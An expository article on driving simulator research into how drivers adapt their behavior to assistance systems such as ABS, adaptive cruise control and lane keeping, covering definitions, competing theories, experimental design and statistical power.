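# Driving simulator studies of behavioral adaptation to driver assistance systems

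## Driver assistance, driving simulators and the meaning of behavioral adaptation

Driver assistance systems take over part of the work of driving, such as braking, steering, or keeping a set speed and distance from the vehicle ahead. Engineers can predict fairly well how such a system will affect the car, but drivers may also change their behavior. Someone whose car keeps its own distance from the truck ahead might stay behind the truck and arrive less tired. The same person might also set a higher speed than before or pick up a phone, and then brake late when the system misses a stopped car. Researchers call such changes behavioral adaptation and have studied them since the 1990s, mostly in driving simulators, by having volunteers drive an artificial road with and without a system.

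Findings on behavioral adaptation are mixed. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) lists studies in which drivers with adaptive cruise control watched the road less and reacted more slowly to hazards, and another in which speed and following distance did not change.

### What the systems do and what they leave to the driver

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) are the simplest case. A tire that stops turning slides and can no longer steer the car. When ABS detects that a wheel is about to lock, it releases and reapplies the brake on that wheel many times a second, so the driver can brake hard and still steer around something. It may never act on an ordinary trip. The driver still chooses the speed, the following distance and when to brake, so *Support to Users*, a guide from the World Road Association (PIARC), lists ABS under "driver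 only" vehicles.

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) continuously adjusts the car's speed to keep to a speed and a gap set by the driver. A radar at the front measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, and when that vehicle is slower, the system cuts the fuel or brakes to restore the chosen gap. Dragutinovic, Brookhuis and colleagues (2005), in *Behavioural effects of Advanced Cruise Control Use*, reported that most systems then on sale worked above 30 km/h, that their radar reached 120 to 150 m, and that drivers could choose a gap of between 1 and 2 seconds. "Stop and go" versions can also brake to a standstill. The driver still steers, remains responsible for the car, and must brake when the system cannot brake hard enough.

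Lane keeping systems follow the lane markings, usually with a camera, and come in two kinds. One briefly pushes the steering when the car drifts toward the line, so the driver still has to steer. The other steers, or adds steering force, all the time, so a driver can relax their grip without the car leaving its lane.

The usual standard for classifying these systems is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE. It sorts automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The levels count only systems that do part of the driving continuously. Automatic emergency braking and lane keeping that pushes the car back into its lane fall outside them, because they intervene only briefly and don't change the driver's job. By the same reasoning, so does ABS. ACC or continuous lane centering on its own is Level 1.

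In partial automation (Level 2), the car controls both speed and steering while the driver watches the road throughout. In a companion chart, SAE (2021) told drivers that they are driving whenever such features are on, even with their feet off the pedals, and that they must supervise constantly. A newer system, Mercedes's MB.Drive Assist Pro, can take a car through city streets, stoplights and construction zones, but the person at the wheel is still legally driving, as Hogan points out in *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro*. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objects that the system handles virtually all the control while the driver keeps the responsibility and gains a difficult extra task, monitoring the system.

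With conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives itself under set conditions, such as in a traffic jam, and the driver may stop watching the road. The driver has to take over when those conditions end or something breaks. This handover is not immediate, so an inattentive driver has some time to get ready (CleanTechnica, 2021, *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels*). Carmakers are still bringing such cars to market. Volkswagen has started tests in Hefei and hopes to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). GM's "eyes-off" system will come first to the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

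*Driving Automation Definitions*, from Newly Possible, gives a rule of thumb that separates Level 2 from Level 3 better than a list of features does: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." The word "expected" matters because SAE defines the levels by the role the design gives the driver, not by what the driver actually does. Someone who stops watching the road with ACC on still has the driver's role and is neglecting it. Finding out how often drivers do this, and with which systems, requires experiments.

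### The OECD definition

The standard definition of behavioral adaptation comes from the OECD's *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990), written by an international group of scientists. The report defines behavioral adaptations as behaviors that may appear after a change to the system of roads, vehicles and road users and that "were not intended by the initiators of the change". According to the report, road users respond to a change in ways that serve their own needs, and the effects range from a gain in safety to a loss. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios still use this definition, and Mbelekani and Yang (2023) apply it to automated vehicles in *Long-term behavioural adaptation and learning curve of humans interacting with AVs*.

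The OECD group accepted that drivers sometimes respond to protection by taking risks, but it deliberately chose the neutral word "adaptation" to avoid committing itself to a theory of why. Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, traces the group's origin to a dispute over seat belts. When Britain was about to make belts compulsory, John Adams argued that drivers who felt safer would kill enough pedestrians and cyclists to cancel out the lives saved in cars. Parliament asked for studies to accompany the law, and two years later, in Pfafferott's account, this had not happened.

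Not everyone uses the term in its neutral sense. Dragutinovic and colleagues quote the OECD definition but then restrict the term to unwanted changes, and Brain on Board's *Behavioural Adaptation*, a page from a Canadian road safety campaign, limits it to changes that harm safety. An experimenter who counts only harmful changes as adaptation will leave other changes out of the results, such as when a driver using ACC relaxes and stops overtaking.

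### Direct effects, adaptation and risk compensation

A direct effect is what the system itself does. If ACC holds a 2-second gap, the gap recorded in the data comes from the software and is not evidence that the driver has adapted. If the driver picks up a phone while ACC holds the gap, that is a change in the driver's own behavior that the designers did not intend.

Behavioral adaptation is easiest to separate from a system's direct effects when the experimenter measures something the system does not control. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding*, used a simulator to study a system that guides the driver through forces on the steering wheel. The system does not control the accelerator, so if people drive faster with it, they have changed their own behavior.

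| System | Direct effect | A change that would count as adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| ABS | The car can still steer under hard braking | Following more closely in everyday traffic |
| ACC | The car holds the set speed and gap | Using a phone |
| Lane keeping | The car weaves less | Driving faster |
| Partial automation | The car holds speed, gap and lane | Looking away from the road for longer |
| Conditional automation | The car drives while the person does something else | Falling asleep and missing the request to take over |

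Risk compensation is a narrower concept than adaptation. It means that people take more risk because they feel better protected. The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis makes a much stronger claim, that people adjust their behavior until risk returns to the level they accept. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) gives an example that shows the difference. Suppose that airbags cut the risk of injury in a given crash by 25 percent. If nobody drives differently, injuries should fall by about 25 percent. If drivers compensate, injuries fall by less, perhaps by 15 percent. If Wilde is right, injuries eventually return to their previous level, unless something changes the level of risk people accept.

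The evidence favors partial compensation. Wilde cited a study of Munich taxis with ABS in support of his view, but Vrolix also describes work by Crandall and Graham on the safety standards that American cars had to meet after 1965. They found signs that the standards increased harm to pedestrians and cyclists, though by far too little to offset the lives saved inside the cars. Martens and Jenssen (2012), in *Behavioural adaptation and acceptance*, similarly conclude that adaptation to assistance systems can reduce their benefit but does not normally eliminate it.

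Behavioral adaptation, risk compensation and risk homeostasis require different experimental evidence. Faster driving with a system, if the designers did not intend it, is enough to show adaptation. To call it risk compensation, the experimenter must also show that the drivers felt safer. A simulator session cannot test homeostasis, because the theory concerns accident rates in whole populations over years. Wilde's critics also complain, as Vrolix notes, that the theory gives no way to measure the level of risk a person accepts.

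### Borderline cases

In *Definition of Behavioural Adaptation*, Rämä and Kulmala (2013) reviewed the terms of the OECD definition and concluded that parts of it needed changing to fit two decades of research on new transport technology. Some of the definition's problems appear as soon as one tries to classify real behavior.

A driver may keep a gap of 2 seconds by hand but set ACC to 1 second. The shorter gap looks like a direct effect because the software holds it, but the driver chose the setting. The designers offered that setting, so they can hardly call its use unforeseen, though they may not have meant it for people who used to keep twice the distance. Studies can deal with this by recording the chosen setting separately from the gap that the car then holds.

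Reading a book while driving with partial automation is clearly behavioral adaptation, and it is dangerous. But reading is an intended use of conditional automation while the car is driving itself. *Safety Assessment of Driver Assistance Systems* (Carsten and Nilsson, 2001) lists freeing the driver for other tasks among the purposes of automated driving. Researchers who compare the two levels therefore have to specify whether they are counting adaptation or normal use.

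Definitions of behavioral adaptation differ on whether it includes slowing down in the rain. *Hierarchical model behavioural adaptation and traffic accidents* would include this, since it defines adaptation as a reaction to any change in the traffic system, including changes in the weather and the driver's own state. The OECD definition excludes it because rain is not a change that someone introduced. That definition does include a driver who sets out on an icy road because the car has good assistance systems. Martens and Jenssen list driving in difficult conditions as an example of adaptation, along with extra trips and road use by novices. An ordinary simulator experiment will miss all of these examples because the volunteers have come to the laboratory to drive and the researcher has already decided on the trip.

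### What a driving simulator is

In a driving simulator, a person turns a steering wheel and presses pedals. A computer calculates many times a second how a real car would respond, and a screen shows the road from the car's new position. Other traffic follows a script. The assistance system is also software, so the researcher can switch it off or make it fail at a chosen moment.

The cheapest simulators are a desktop screen with a game wheel and pedals. A fixed-base simulator may put the driver in a real car body surrounded by wide screens, but the car does not move. In a moving-base simulator, motorized legs, and sometimes rails, move and tilt the cabin so that the driver feels some of the braking and cornering. The cabin can only travel a short distance, so during a long stop it tilts forward, using gravity to imitate the pull of the brakes. Dragutinovic and colleagues tabulate eight experiments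 on ACC, of which five used a fixed-base simulator and three a moving-base one.

Researchers can use a simulator to test, for example, whether drivers with ACC brake later for a car that has stopped in their lane. Forty people can meet the same stopped car at the same bend, and nobody is injured if they hit it. Staging this on a real road would put people in danger, and a researcher who waited for it to happen by chance would get a different car, speed and weather for every driver.

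Accident statistics are a poor way to study behavioral adaptation. Dragutinovic and colleagues point out that ten years after ACC went on sale, too few cars had it for accident data to be available. Even good data, they add, would show only the overall change in accidents, not the part due to adaptation. Carsten and Nilsson argue that no predictive science can reveal in advance how users will respond to a system, so someone has to test it. They also think final proof of safety has to come from trials on real roads. That caution applies to every simulator result until someone has compared it with driving on the road.

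### Time headway, time to collision and lane position

Time headway is the gap between a car's front bumper and the rear bumper of the vehicle ahead, divided by the car's own speed. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, a 40 m gap gives a headway of 40 / 27.8 = 1.44 seconds, which is how long the car will take to reach the place where the other vehicle's rear bumper is now. Some simulators log the distance between the centers of the two cars. Using that distance as the gap would add 0.16 seconds to the headway in this example if both cars were 4.5 m long.

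Time to collision (TTC) divides the same gap by the closing speed, the difference between the two cars' speeds. If the car ahead is doing 80 km/h, the closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.6 m/s, and the TTC is 40 / 5.6 = 7.2 seconds. If the car ahead brakes to 50 km/h while the gap is still 40 m, the TTC drops to 2.9 seconds. The headway is 1.44 seconds in both cases, because it describes how closely a person follows, while TTC describes how urgent a conflict has become. When both cars go at the same speed, the TTC is infinite, so an average over a whole drive means little, and studies usually report the lowest value during an event.

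Lane position variability (SDLP) is the standard deviation of the car's sideways position in the lane. For n readings y₁ to yₙ with mean ȳ:

SDLP = √[ Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / (n − 1) ]

Five readings of 10, 30, 20, 0 and 40 cm from the lane center have a mean of 20 cm and an SDLP of 15.8 cm. A real recording has thousands of readings. A driver who holds the car steadily 20 cm off center has an SDLP of zero, because SDLP measures only weaving around the mean position.

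Once a system is on, all of these numbers describe the driver only where the driver has control. Mean headway with ACC largely reflects the gap setting, and a low SDLP with lane keeping largely reflects the steering software. Comparing studies is even harder when researchers measure different things. Of the nine studies that Dragutinovic and colleagues collected, five reported mean time headway, one reported distance in meters, one reported the headway drivers preferred, and two gave no headway results, so they could not be combined into an average effect of ACC on following distance.

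## Deciding what to test and designing the experiment

Suppose that drivers with ACC brake later than other drivers for a stopped car. They may have felt safe enough to take a bigger risk, or their attention may have wandered because they had less to do. They may have trusted the system to stop, or not known that its radar filters out stationary vehicles. Comparing braking times alone can't distinguish these explanations, which call for different remedies. For example, a clearer owner's manual would help drivers who don't know the system's limits, but not those whose attention wanders.

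### Rival explanations and their predictions

In risk homeostasis, the level of risk that people accept is the one at which they expect the best balance of gains and losses. Wilde calls it the target level. Jackson (1991), in *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory*, gives Wilde's formula for a whole population:

A = R × H × N

A is the total loss from accidents, R the average target level of risk, H the average number of hours people spend on the road, and N the number of people. The formula has no term for vehicles, so better brakes can reduce accidents only until drivers notice the improvement and compensate. To reduce accidents permanently, a government would have to change R, for example by paying a bonus for accident-free driving. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes mentions several ways drivers could restore their level of risk at the wheel, including changes in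 speed, overtaking and attention. This makes the theory hard to refute, because an experimenter who finds no change in speed may have missed a change in attention.

Drivers may also adapt because the system leaves them with spare mental capacity. Young and Stanton (2004) suggested in *Taking the load off* that ACC could reduce mental as well as physical effort, because it takes over judging closing speeds as well as pressing the pedals. They measured spare capacity with a visual task that drivers did only when they felt they had time. If ACC frees capacity, drivers should get more answers right with it on. This doesn't show how drivers would use that capacity on a real trip, where they could watch the road or read messages. If spare capacity fully explains the adaptation, they should go back to watching the road when the traffic becomes more demanding.

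Other researchers emphasize trust. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the term "misuse" for relying on automation too much. A related idea is complacency, in which people stop watching because they assume, without good reason, that everything is working. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios summarize this work along with a model by Rudin-Brown and Noy (2002), in which behavior depends on the driver's mental picture of the driving task. Personality, trust in the system and feedback from it all shape that picture. On this account, two drivers with the same system and workload will behave differently if one trusts the system more, and a driver who has just seen it fail should watch the road more closely.

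Kovordányi (2005), in *When will Advanced Driver Support Systems be User-Adaptive?*, explains adaptation as reinforcement learning, the process by which people repeat what has worked. A driver who turns the wheel expects a certain outcome and compares it with what happens:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

V(t) is the expected value of the maneuver, V(t+1) the value of the outcome, r(t) a reward between −1 and 1, and γ the weight the driver gives to the future. The result, δ(t), is the amount by which the expectation changes. In an invented example, a driver who corrects the steering late expects a value of 0.4, but a lane keeping system keeps the car in its lane, so the outcome is worth 0.7. With a reward of 0.1 and γ at 0.9, δ is 0.1 + 0.63 − 0.4 = 0.33. The driver now expects more from steering late, and after many such corrections relies on the system's help to drive faster or less attentively.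 Kovordányi thinks much of this happens below awareness, in which case drivers will not report it on a questionnaire.

Finally, drivers may misunderstand what the system can do. Kovordányi describes a simulator experiment by Nilsson (1995) in which drivers with ACC had more collisions than a control group when they came upon a stationary queue. The ACC could not detect stationary objects and gave no warning. Even careful drivers had no reason to brake early if they believed the ACC would brake for the queue.

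To separate these explanations, the experimenter has to change one thing and leave the others alone.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Target level of risk | Add a protective system and keep the cost of accidents the same | Accidents fall at first, then return to their old level |
| Spare mental capacity | Make the traffic ahead steady or erratic | Drivers do more of a side task only where the system lightens their work |
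| Trust | Describe the same system as dependable or as a prototype | The two groups watch the road differently from the first minute |
| Learning from outcomes | Vary the number of times the system quietly corrects the driver | Safety margins shrink with each correction, even if drivers report no change |
| Incomplete understanding | Tell some drivers what the system cannot detect | Those drivers brake in time for stopped cars and otherwise drive like the rest |

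Trust and learning are the hardest pair to tell apart because people usually come to trust a system by watching it work. Kovordányi planned an experiment with 30 drivers, half with an ordinary ACC and half with one that would give less support whenever the driver sped or stopped paying attention. If the second group drove more carefully, either learning or trust could explain it, since an inconsistent system is harder to trust. The first minute of driving is more informative because the experimenter can already have influenced trust by describing the system, while the drivers have had almost no outcomes to learn from.

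### Speed limits, fines and accident costs

Jackson's thesis fully describes a simulator test of risk homeostasis published in a journal in 1994. Twenty-four students drove through a grid of streets with traffic lights and pedestrians. After 10 minutes of practice, each made four 10-minute drives, one for each combination of speed limit (40 or 60 km/h) and penalty per accident (50 cents or 2 dollars). An accident meant hitting something, running a red light or crossing the center line three times. To encourage the students to hurry, Jackson promised them 5 cents for every second by which they beat the average time.

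The first 12 students believed they had a 25 percent chance of a speed check on each drive and could be fined up to 2 dollars for speeding. The last 12 believed a check was certain and the fine could be up to 4 dollars. Jackson never actually checked anyone's speed.

If Wilde is right, accidents should depend on the penalty for having one and not on the speed limit. Jackson found this pattern. The higher accident penalty cut accidents roughly in half and reduced the number of red lights students ran from 1.02 to 0.43 per drive. Raising the speed limit made students drive faster, and under the heavier fines their average speed while moving rose from 30.6 to 36.2 km/h. But neither the limit nor the fines had a significant effect on accidents.

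The halving of accidents does little to favor Wilde's theory over its rivals, because almost any theory predicts that drivers will take more care when mistakes cost more. Only the null results could distinguish it from the others, and they are weak. A study of 24 drivers, each measured under both speed limits, has about a 65 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and there were slightly fewer accidents under the lower limit. The comparison of fines, with 12 drivers in each group, has only about a 20 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Jackson also raised the fines partway through because the early participants kept speeding, so drivers were not randomly assigned to the fines they faced.

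Compensation was also incomplete. An accident cost four times as much under the higher penalty, but drivers had half as many accidents. Keeping their total loss constant would have required a quarter as many. Jackson replies that people dislike crashing even when it carries no penalty, as drivers in the pilot had shown, so the total penalty, including this dislike, rose less than fourfold. Jackson adds that a higher penalty should also lower the target level of risk. Both replies are reasonable, but with them the theory no longer predicts a definite number, and Jackson concedes that it may never be possible to work out how far the target moves.

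Jackson's method of counting accidents raises another doubt. The computer could not tell when a driver had crossed the line as the instructions defined it, so Jackson recorded line crossings and red lights by eye, knowing which penalty applied. By this count, center line crossings fell from 1.31 to 0.83 per drive under the higher penalty. The computer's record, which placed the line slightly differently, showed no significant change. Using a scorer who did not know the penalty would have shown whether this knowledge biased the count. The study also used a speed limit in place of a safety system such as ABS, although a speed limit restricts drivers and ABS protects them.

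### When drivers begin to feel risk

According to Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala's zero-risk theory, drivers feel no risk most of the time because they keep to safety margins they have learned. They feel it only when they cross one. By contrast, drivers who kept risk at a target level would have to sense it all the time.

*Testing Models of Driver Behaviour* (Lewis-Evans, 2012) reports an experiment on this disagreement. Forty people followed a car at 50 km/h on a residential street while the simulator controlled their speed and held the headway at one of eight values from 0.5 to 4.0 seconds. The drivers only steered. After each drive of about three minutes, they rated risk, difficulty, effort and comfort from 1 to 7.

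The ratings stayed low and nearly flat as headway fell from 4.0 to about 2 seconds, then climbed at shorter headways. When these Dutch drivers drove on the right, their familiar side, headway explained only 3 percent of the variation in felt risk between 4.0 and 2.5 seconds but 33 percent between 2.0 and 0.5 seconds. Neither driving on the left nor experience made much difference. Lewis-Evans found a similar threshold for speed when the simulator changed people's speed to as much as 30 km/h above or below the one they preferred.

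In *The Influence of Time Headway on Subjective Driver States in Adaptive Cruise Control*, Siebert, Oehl and Pfister (2014) repeated the headway experiment with 33 drivers at 50, 100 and 150 km/h. The threshold again lay between 2.0 and 1.5 seconds at all three speeds. At a headway of 4 seconds, 21 of the 33 drivers reported no risk at 50 km/h, 24 at 100 km/h and 18 at 150 km/h. These numbers fit zero-risk theory better than Wilde's. Wilde held that the comparison with the target level of risk is automatic but can be "called into full consciousness by questioning the individual", yet most drivers reported no risk when questioned at this headway.

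Fuller, McHugh and Pender (2008) showed people videos of a road at different speeds, and ratings of felt risk rose steadily with speed. Lewis-Evans notes that the videos ran in order from slowest to fastest, whereas a later simulator study with speeds in random order found a threshold. People who see each clip run a little faster than the last can easily guess that their ratings should rise, so random order is safer.

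Lewis-Evans accepts that a seven-point scale and half-second steps in headway may be too coarse to catch small changes. The drivers also could not change the gap, so the ratings show what they felt at each headway but not whether they would have adjusted the gap in response.

The threshold matters when testing risk compensation. If ACC lengthens a driver's headway from 2.5 to 3 seconds, but the driver already felt no risk at 2.5 seconds, the system cannot have made them feel safer, and any change in their behavior needs another explanation. An experiment on compensation should therefore include conditions that people find risky without the system.

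### Control group or own baseline

An experimenter can compare drivers who have the system with a control group who don't, or compare each driver with and without it. People differ a lot in how fast they drive and how closely they follow other cars, and comparing drivers with themselves removes most of this variation. It can also reveal effects that a comparison of groups misses. Jackson describes an experiment by Streff and Geller (1988) in which people drove a go-kart for two sets of 15 laps, with or without a seat belt. Those who put on a belt for the second set sped up more than the others. But there was no difference between belted and unbelted drivers when they were compared as groups, perhaps because people respond to a change in protection rather than to its level.

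Jackson also found a flaw in that experiment. The group that later put on belts had been slower than the other unbelted group from the start, so it had more room to speed up. A baseline drive for every participant exposes such differences between groups, and the experimenter should check the baseline data before looking at the effect of the system.

The main danger of testing the same drivers twice is that they improve with practice. In their 1997 study of ACC failure, Stanton and colleagues had everyone drive manually first, then with ACC, and then through the failure. Drivers did better on the side task with ACC, and the researchers concluded that ACC had reduced their mental workload. Young and Stanton later judged that practice was the more likely reason for the improvement. The usual remedy is to have half the drivers start with the system and half without it.

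Alternating the order does not fully solve the problem if the system changes how people drive afterward. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a study by Miller and Boyle (2019) in which drivers who had used lane keeping kept taking long glances away from the road after returning to manual driving. Suppose that ACC adds 6 km/h to a normal speed of 100 km/h, and that half of this increase carries over into a later manual drive. Drivers who start manually show the full difference of 6 km/h, while those who start with ACC go from 106 to 103 km/h, a difference of 3. The average is 4.5, so the study underestimates the effect by a quarter. The carryover is visible in the manual speeds, which average 100 km/h for the half who start manually and 103 for the other half. In that case, comparing only the first drives avoids the carryover, but it is less precise because it compares two separate groups. A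 control group that makes both drives manually will show how much of any change comes from practice.

### Free or fixed speed

If drivers can choose their speed, an experimenter can see whether they use a system to go faster. But their speed then affects the other measurements. For example, a driver who finds a task hard can slow down until it is easy, and the workload score will show no difference. Young and Stanton therefore asked drivers to follow a car at a steady 112 km/h.

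Fixing the speed created another problem. ACC does little more than ordinary cruise control behind a car that never changes speed, and an experienced driver hardly has to think about the gap even without ACC. Young and Stanton concluded that this explained why some studies had found no reduction in workload with ACC. They advised that the car ahead should vary its speed in future experiments. A reader who sees identical workload scores with and without ACC should check whether the car in front kept a constant speed.

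*What determines drivers' speed?* (Melman, Abbink and colleagues, 2018) shows why a test of theory needs both free-speed and fixed-speed runs. Twenty-four people drove between rows of cones, with clearance on each side of the car ranging from 0.9 m down to 0.1 m. They made one run at a speed they chose and two at fixed speeds of 90 and 130 km/h. If drivers choose their speed to keep a quantity such as felt risk constant, that quantity should change with lane width when the speed is fixed and stay about the same when drivers choose their speed.

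People did drive faster in wider lanes, but none of the three quantities that theorists had proposed passed both tests. The skin's electrical response, a sign of tension, did not respond clearly enough to lane width at fixed speeds. Reported effort and the time the car would take to cross the lane edge if the driver held the wheel still both did respond, but they also changed when drivers could choose their speed. How often drivers reversed their steering did better than all three, although Melman and colleagues had not set out to test it as a theory.

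The experiment also casts doubt on a finding that Wilde used to develop risk homeostasis. In the early 1960s, Taylor measured the skin response of 12 drivers near London and found it about as high on fast country roads as in slow shopping streets. Drivers may hold their tension constant, but Taylor admitted that the same result would be expected if skin response were unrelated to the risk of driving.

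### Free or instructed use of the system

Instructing all drivers to keep the system on gives them the same exposure and simplifies the comparison, but it removes the decision whether to use the system, which drivers make on every real trip. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed drivers who all owned cars with assistance systems, but some had little or no experience of using them. An experiment with instructed use measures a system's effect while it is on, so it may overstate the effect on people who would leave it off.

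When drivers can choose when to use a system, periods with it on are not comparable with periods with it off. Drivers tend to switch on adaptive cruise control (ACC) when the road is clear, so their average speed will be higher with it on even if ACC has no effect on how they drive. A sign of this error is that most of the system-on time falls on the emptiest stretches of road. The experimenter can avoid it by comparing whole drives between people who had the system available, whether or not they used it, and people who did not, and by reporting separately how often the first group switched it on.

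### Length of exposure

Siebert and colleagues gave their drivers one minute at each headway. The drives in Jackson's experiment and in Young and Stanton's lasted 10 minutes. These periods are long enough to measure a feeling or a workload score, but explanations based on trust and learning both concern changes that build up with use. The drives are even less suited to testing Wilde's theory. According to Jackson, Wilde thought drivers in real traffic need at least a year to notice that a measure has changed the accident rate.

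An experiment that gives drivers little time with a system may underestimate adaptation, because new users have not yet had time to become complacent. It may also overestimate errors, because drivers know less about the system's limits than they will later. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios mention a month-long simulator study by Muslim and Itoh (2021) in which drivers understood a collision avoidance system better and responded better as they gained experience.

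To check for this, the experimenter can divide each drive into blocks of a few minutes and plot the outcome for each. If glances away from the road are still getting longer in the last block, the session average is a poor guide to what regular users will do.

### Emergencies and what a crash costs

Volunteers in a simulator suspect that something will happen, and after the first emergency they know it. Nilsson's drivers met three critical situations on one route: hard braking by the cars ahead, a car pulling out in front of them, and the stationary queue. Kovordányi's planned experiment added two more and spaced all five irregularly. Irregular spacing keeps drivers from predicting when the next emergency will come, but by the third one they will expect another.

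Drivers who expect an emergency watch the road and keep a foot near the brake. This reduces the difference the experiment is meant to detect, because a complacent driver with adaptive cruise control becomes as alert as the control group. Reaction times fall from one event to the next, and the two groups converge. Only the first event is a true surprise, so researchers should report it separately. A study that depends on surprise can have only one such event per driver, which rules out comparing the same driver with and without the system and requires a much larger sample.

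Because nobody gets hurt in a simulator, the experimenter also has to decide what penalty, if any, a crash will carry. In Jackson's study, an extra penalty of $1.50 per accident halved the number of accidents while leaving speed almost unchanged. A study with no penalty may therefore record more crashes than one with a penalty, even with the same system and road. Melman and colleagues used an unpleasant penalty that involved no money, playing a loud tone and showing a red dot on the screen when a driver hit a cone.

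Whether drivers gain anything by taking risks also affects the results. Siebert and colleagues told drivers to keep the distance they would keep in real life, and they followed at about 3 seconds at 50 km/h. The drivers in Lewis-Evans's experiment, who were told to follow as closely as they comfortably could, chose 1.78 seconds. The wording of the instruction probably accounts for much of this difference, but Siebert and colleagues also point out that their drivers gained nothing by following closely, because they could not overtake and the drive took the same time whatever they did. An experiment may find no risk compensation simply because drivers had no reason to take risks. A time bonus can supply a reason, provided that it is the same with and without the system, and the report should state its size.

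### Dropout from simulator sickness

Some people feel sick in a simulator when the screen shows movement that their bodies do not feel. They may stop early, and those who stay may drive slowly or avoid sharp braking to limit the nausea. Sickness may also depend on the assistance system being tested, in which case it could bias comparisons between driving with and without the system as well as reduce the sample.

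Suppose that 40 people start in each of two groups and that ACC brakes more smoothly than most drivers do. Thirty-eight finish with ACC, but only 30 finish in the manual group. If the 10 who quit the manual group were mostly cautious, slow drivers, those who remain will be faster on average than the group that started. This could hide a real increase in speed with ACC. Different completion rates are a warning sign, so a report should give the number who started and finished in each condition, along with the baseline speeds of those who left. Measuring simulator sickness symptoms before and after each drive also helps.

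Dropout also leaves the order of conditions unbalanced across drivers. Melman and colleagues tested four lane widths, which can be arranged in 24 orders, and gave each of their 24 drivers a different one. Losing one driver would have left one order unused, so experimenters should plan to replace people who leave.

Readers can sometimes tell from the statistics that drivers are missing from an analysis. Young and Stanton recruited 12 people for an experiment with four conditions. A standard repeated-measures test on all 12 would have (4 − 1) × (12 − 1) = 33 error degrees of freedom, but their test of how often drivers left the lane has 30, which corresponds to 11 people. The reason is probably harmless, since they say they removed extreme values before the analysis. When a study doesn't explain such a gap, readers have reason to ask which drivers are missing.

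### How many drivers are enough

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power. They call a result significant if chance alone would produce an effect at least as large as the one observed less than 5 percent of the time. They express the size of the effect as d, the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.5 is a medium effect.

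Say that drivers' average speeds have a standard deviation of 10 km/h and that the experimenter wants to detect an increase of 5 km/h with lane keeping, so that d = 5 / 10 = 0.5. For two separate groups, the approximate number of drivers in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.25 ≈ 63

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. A small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the sample brings the number to 64 per group, or 128 drivers in all. If each person drives both with and without the system, the formula has no factor of 2 and gives 31 drivers, or 34 after the correction.

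The two values of d are based on different standard deviations. When drivers serve as their own baseline, d uses the standard deviation of the individual changes in speed instead of that of the speeds themselves. The changes vary less if fast drivers stay fast and slow drivers stay slow. With a correlation of 0.8 between a person's two drives, the standard deviation of the changes is 10 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 6.3 km/h. The same 5 km/h increase then gives d = 0.79, and about 15 drivers are enough. With a correlation of 0.5, the study needs 34 drivers. A pilot study can provide an estimate of the correlation. The experimenter should also recruit more drivers to cover dropout, for example 40 instead of 34 if 15 percent are likely to leave.

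A study that compares collisions needs more drivers than one that compares speeds, because each driver contributes only a yes or a no. If 10 percent of the control group and 30 percent of the adaptive cruise control (ACC) group would hit a stopped car, the study needs about 62 drivers in each group to detect even this tripling of risk with 80 percent power.

Early simulator experiments on ACC had between 12 and 38 drivers each. With 12 people measured twice, or 38 split into two groups, the chance of detecting a medium effect is only about one in three. In Nilsson's experiment, drivers with ACC braked later in two of the three situations and crashed more often into a stationary queue, but most of the differences were not significant. Kovordányi attributes this to small groups, large differences between individuals, or both. Nonsignificant differences are not evidence that ACC is harmless.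 Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find, because only a large difference can reach significance with so few people. A meta-analysis can pool small studies only if they measured the same outcome.

Anyone who reports a null result should give a confidence interval, the range of effects that the data are compatible with. If the interval for the change in speed runs from −1 to +1 km/h, the system has little effect on speed under the conditions of that experiment, whereas an interval from −4 to +8 km/h does not rule out an increase large enough to matter.

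## Testing anti-lock brakes and collision warnings

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) and collision warnings don't activate on most trips, so drivers have little experience of them to adapt to. By contrast, drivers who use adaptive cruise control can feel it working for hours at a time. Anyone who drives differently because of ABS must be acting on a belief about it or on the memory of a few hard stops.

In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), Leonard Evans quotes an argument from the late 1930s, which predates ABS, that better brakes would not make driving safer. According to this argument, better brakes shorten a car's stopping distance, but "the driver soon learns this new zone" and keeps the same relative margin as before. This is plausible for ordinary brakes, because drivers learn something about them from every stop. But a gentle stop feels the same with ABS as without it, so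 a driver can only learn what ABS adds by braking hard enough to trigger it.

### How often drivers feel ABS work

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ran a research program on ABS in the 1990s and early 2000s. For one of its studies, *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent instrumented cars to 12 commuters in Ohio for two months each, one month with ABS working and one without. ABS came on 17 times. The researchers could classify 15 of these events from video, and only one looked like an emergency, when a woman joining the interstate got too close to the car ahead and briefly braked hard. In seven cases the driver had braked over a bump or rough patch.

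The 12 commuters each had a round trip of about 90 miles (145 km). Assuming 20 working days a month, they drove about 21,600 miles to and from work with ABS on, and the ABS helped in one near-emergency.

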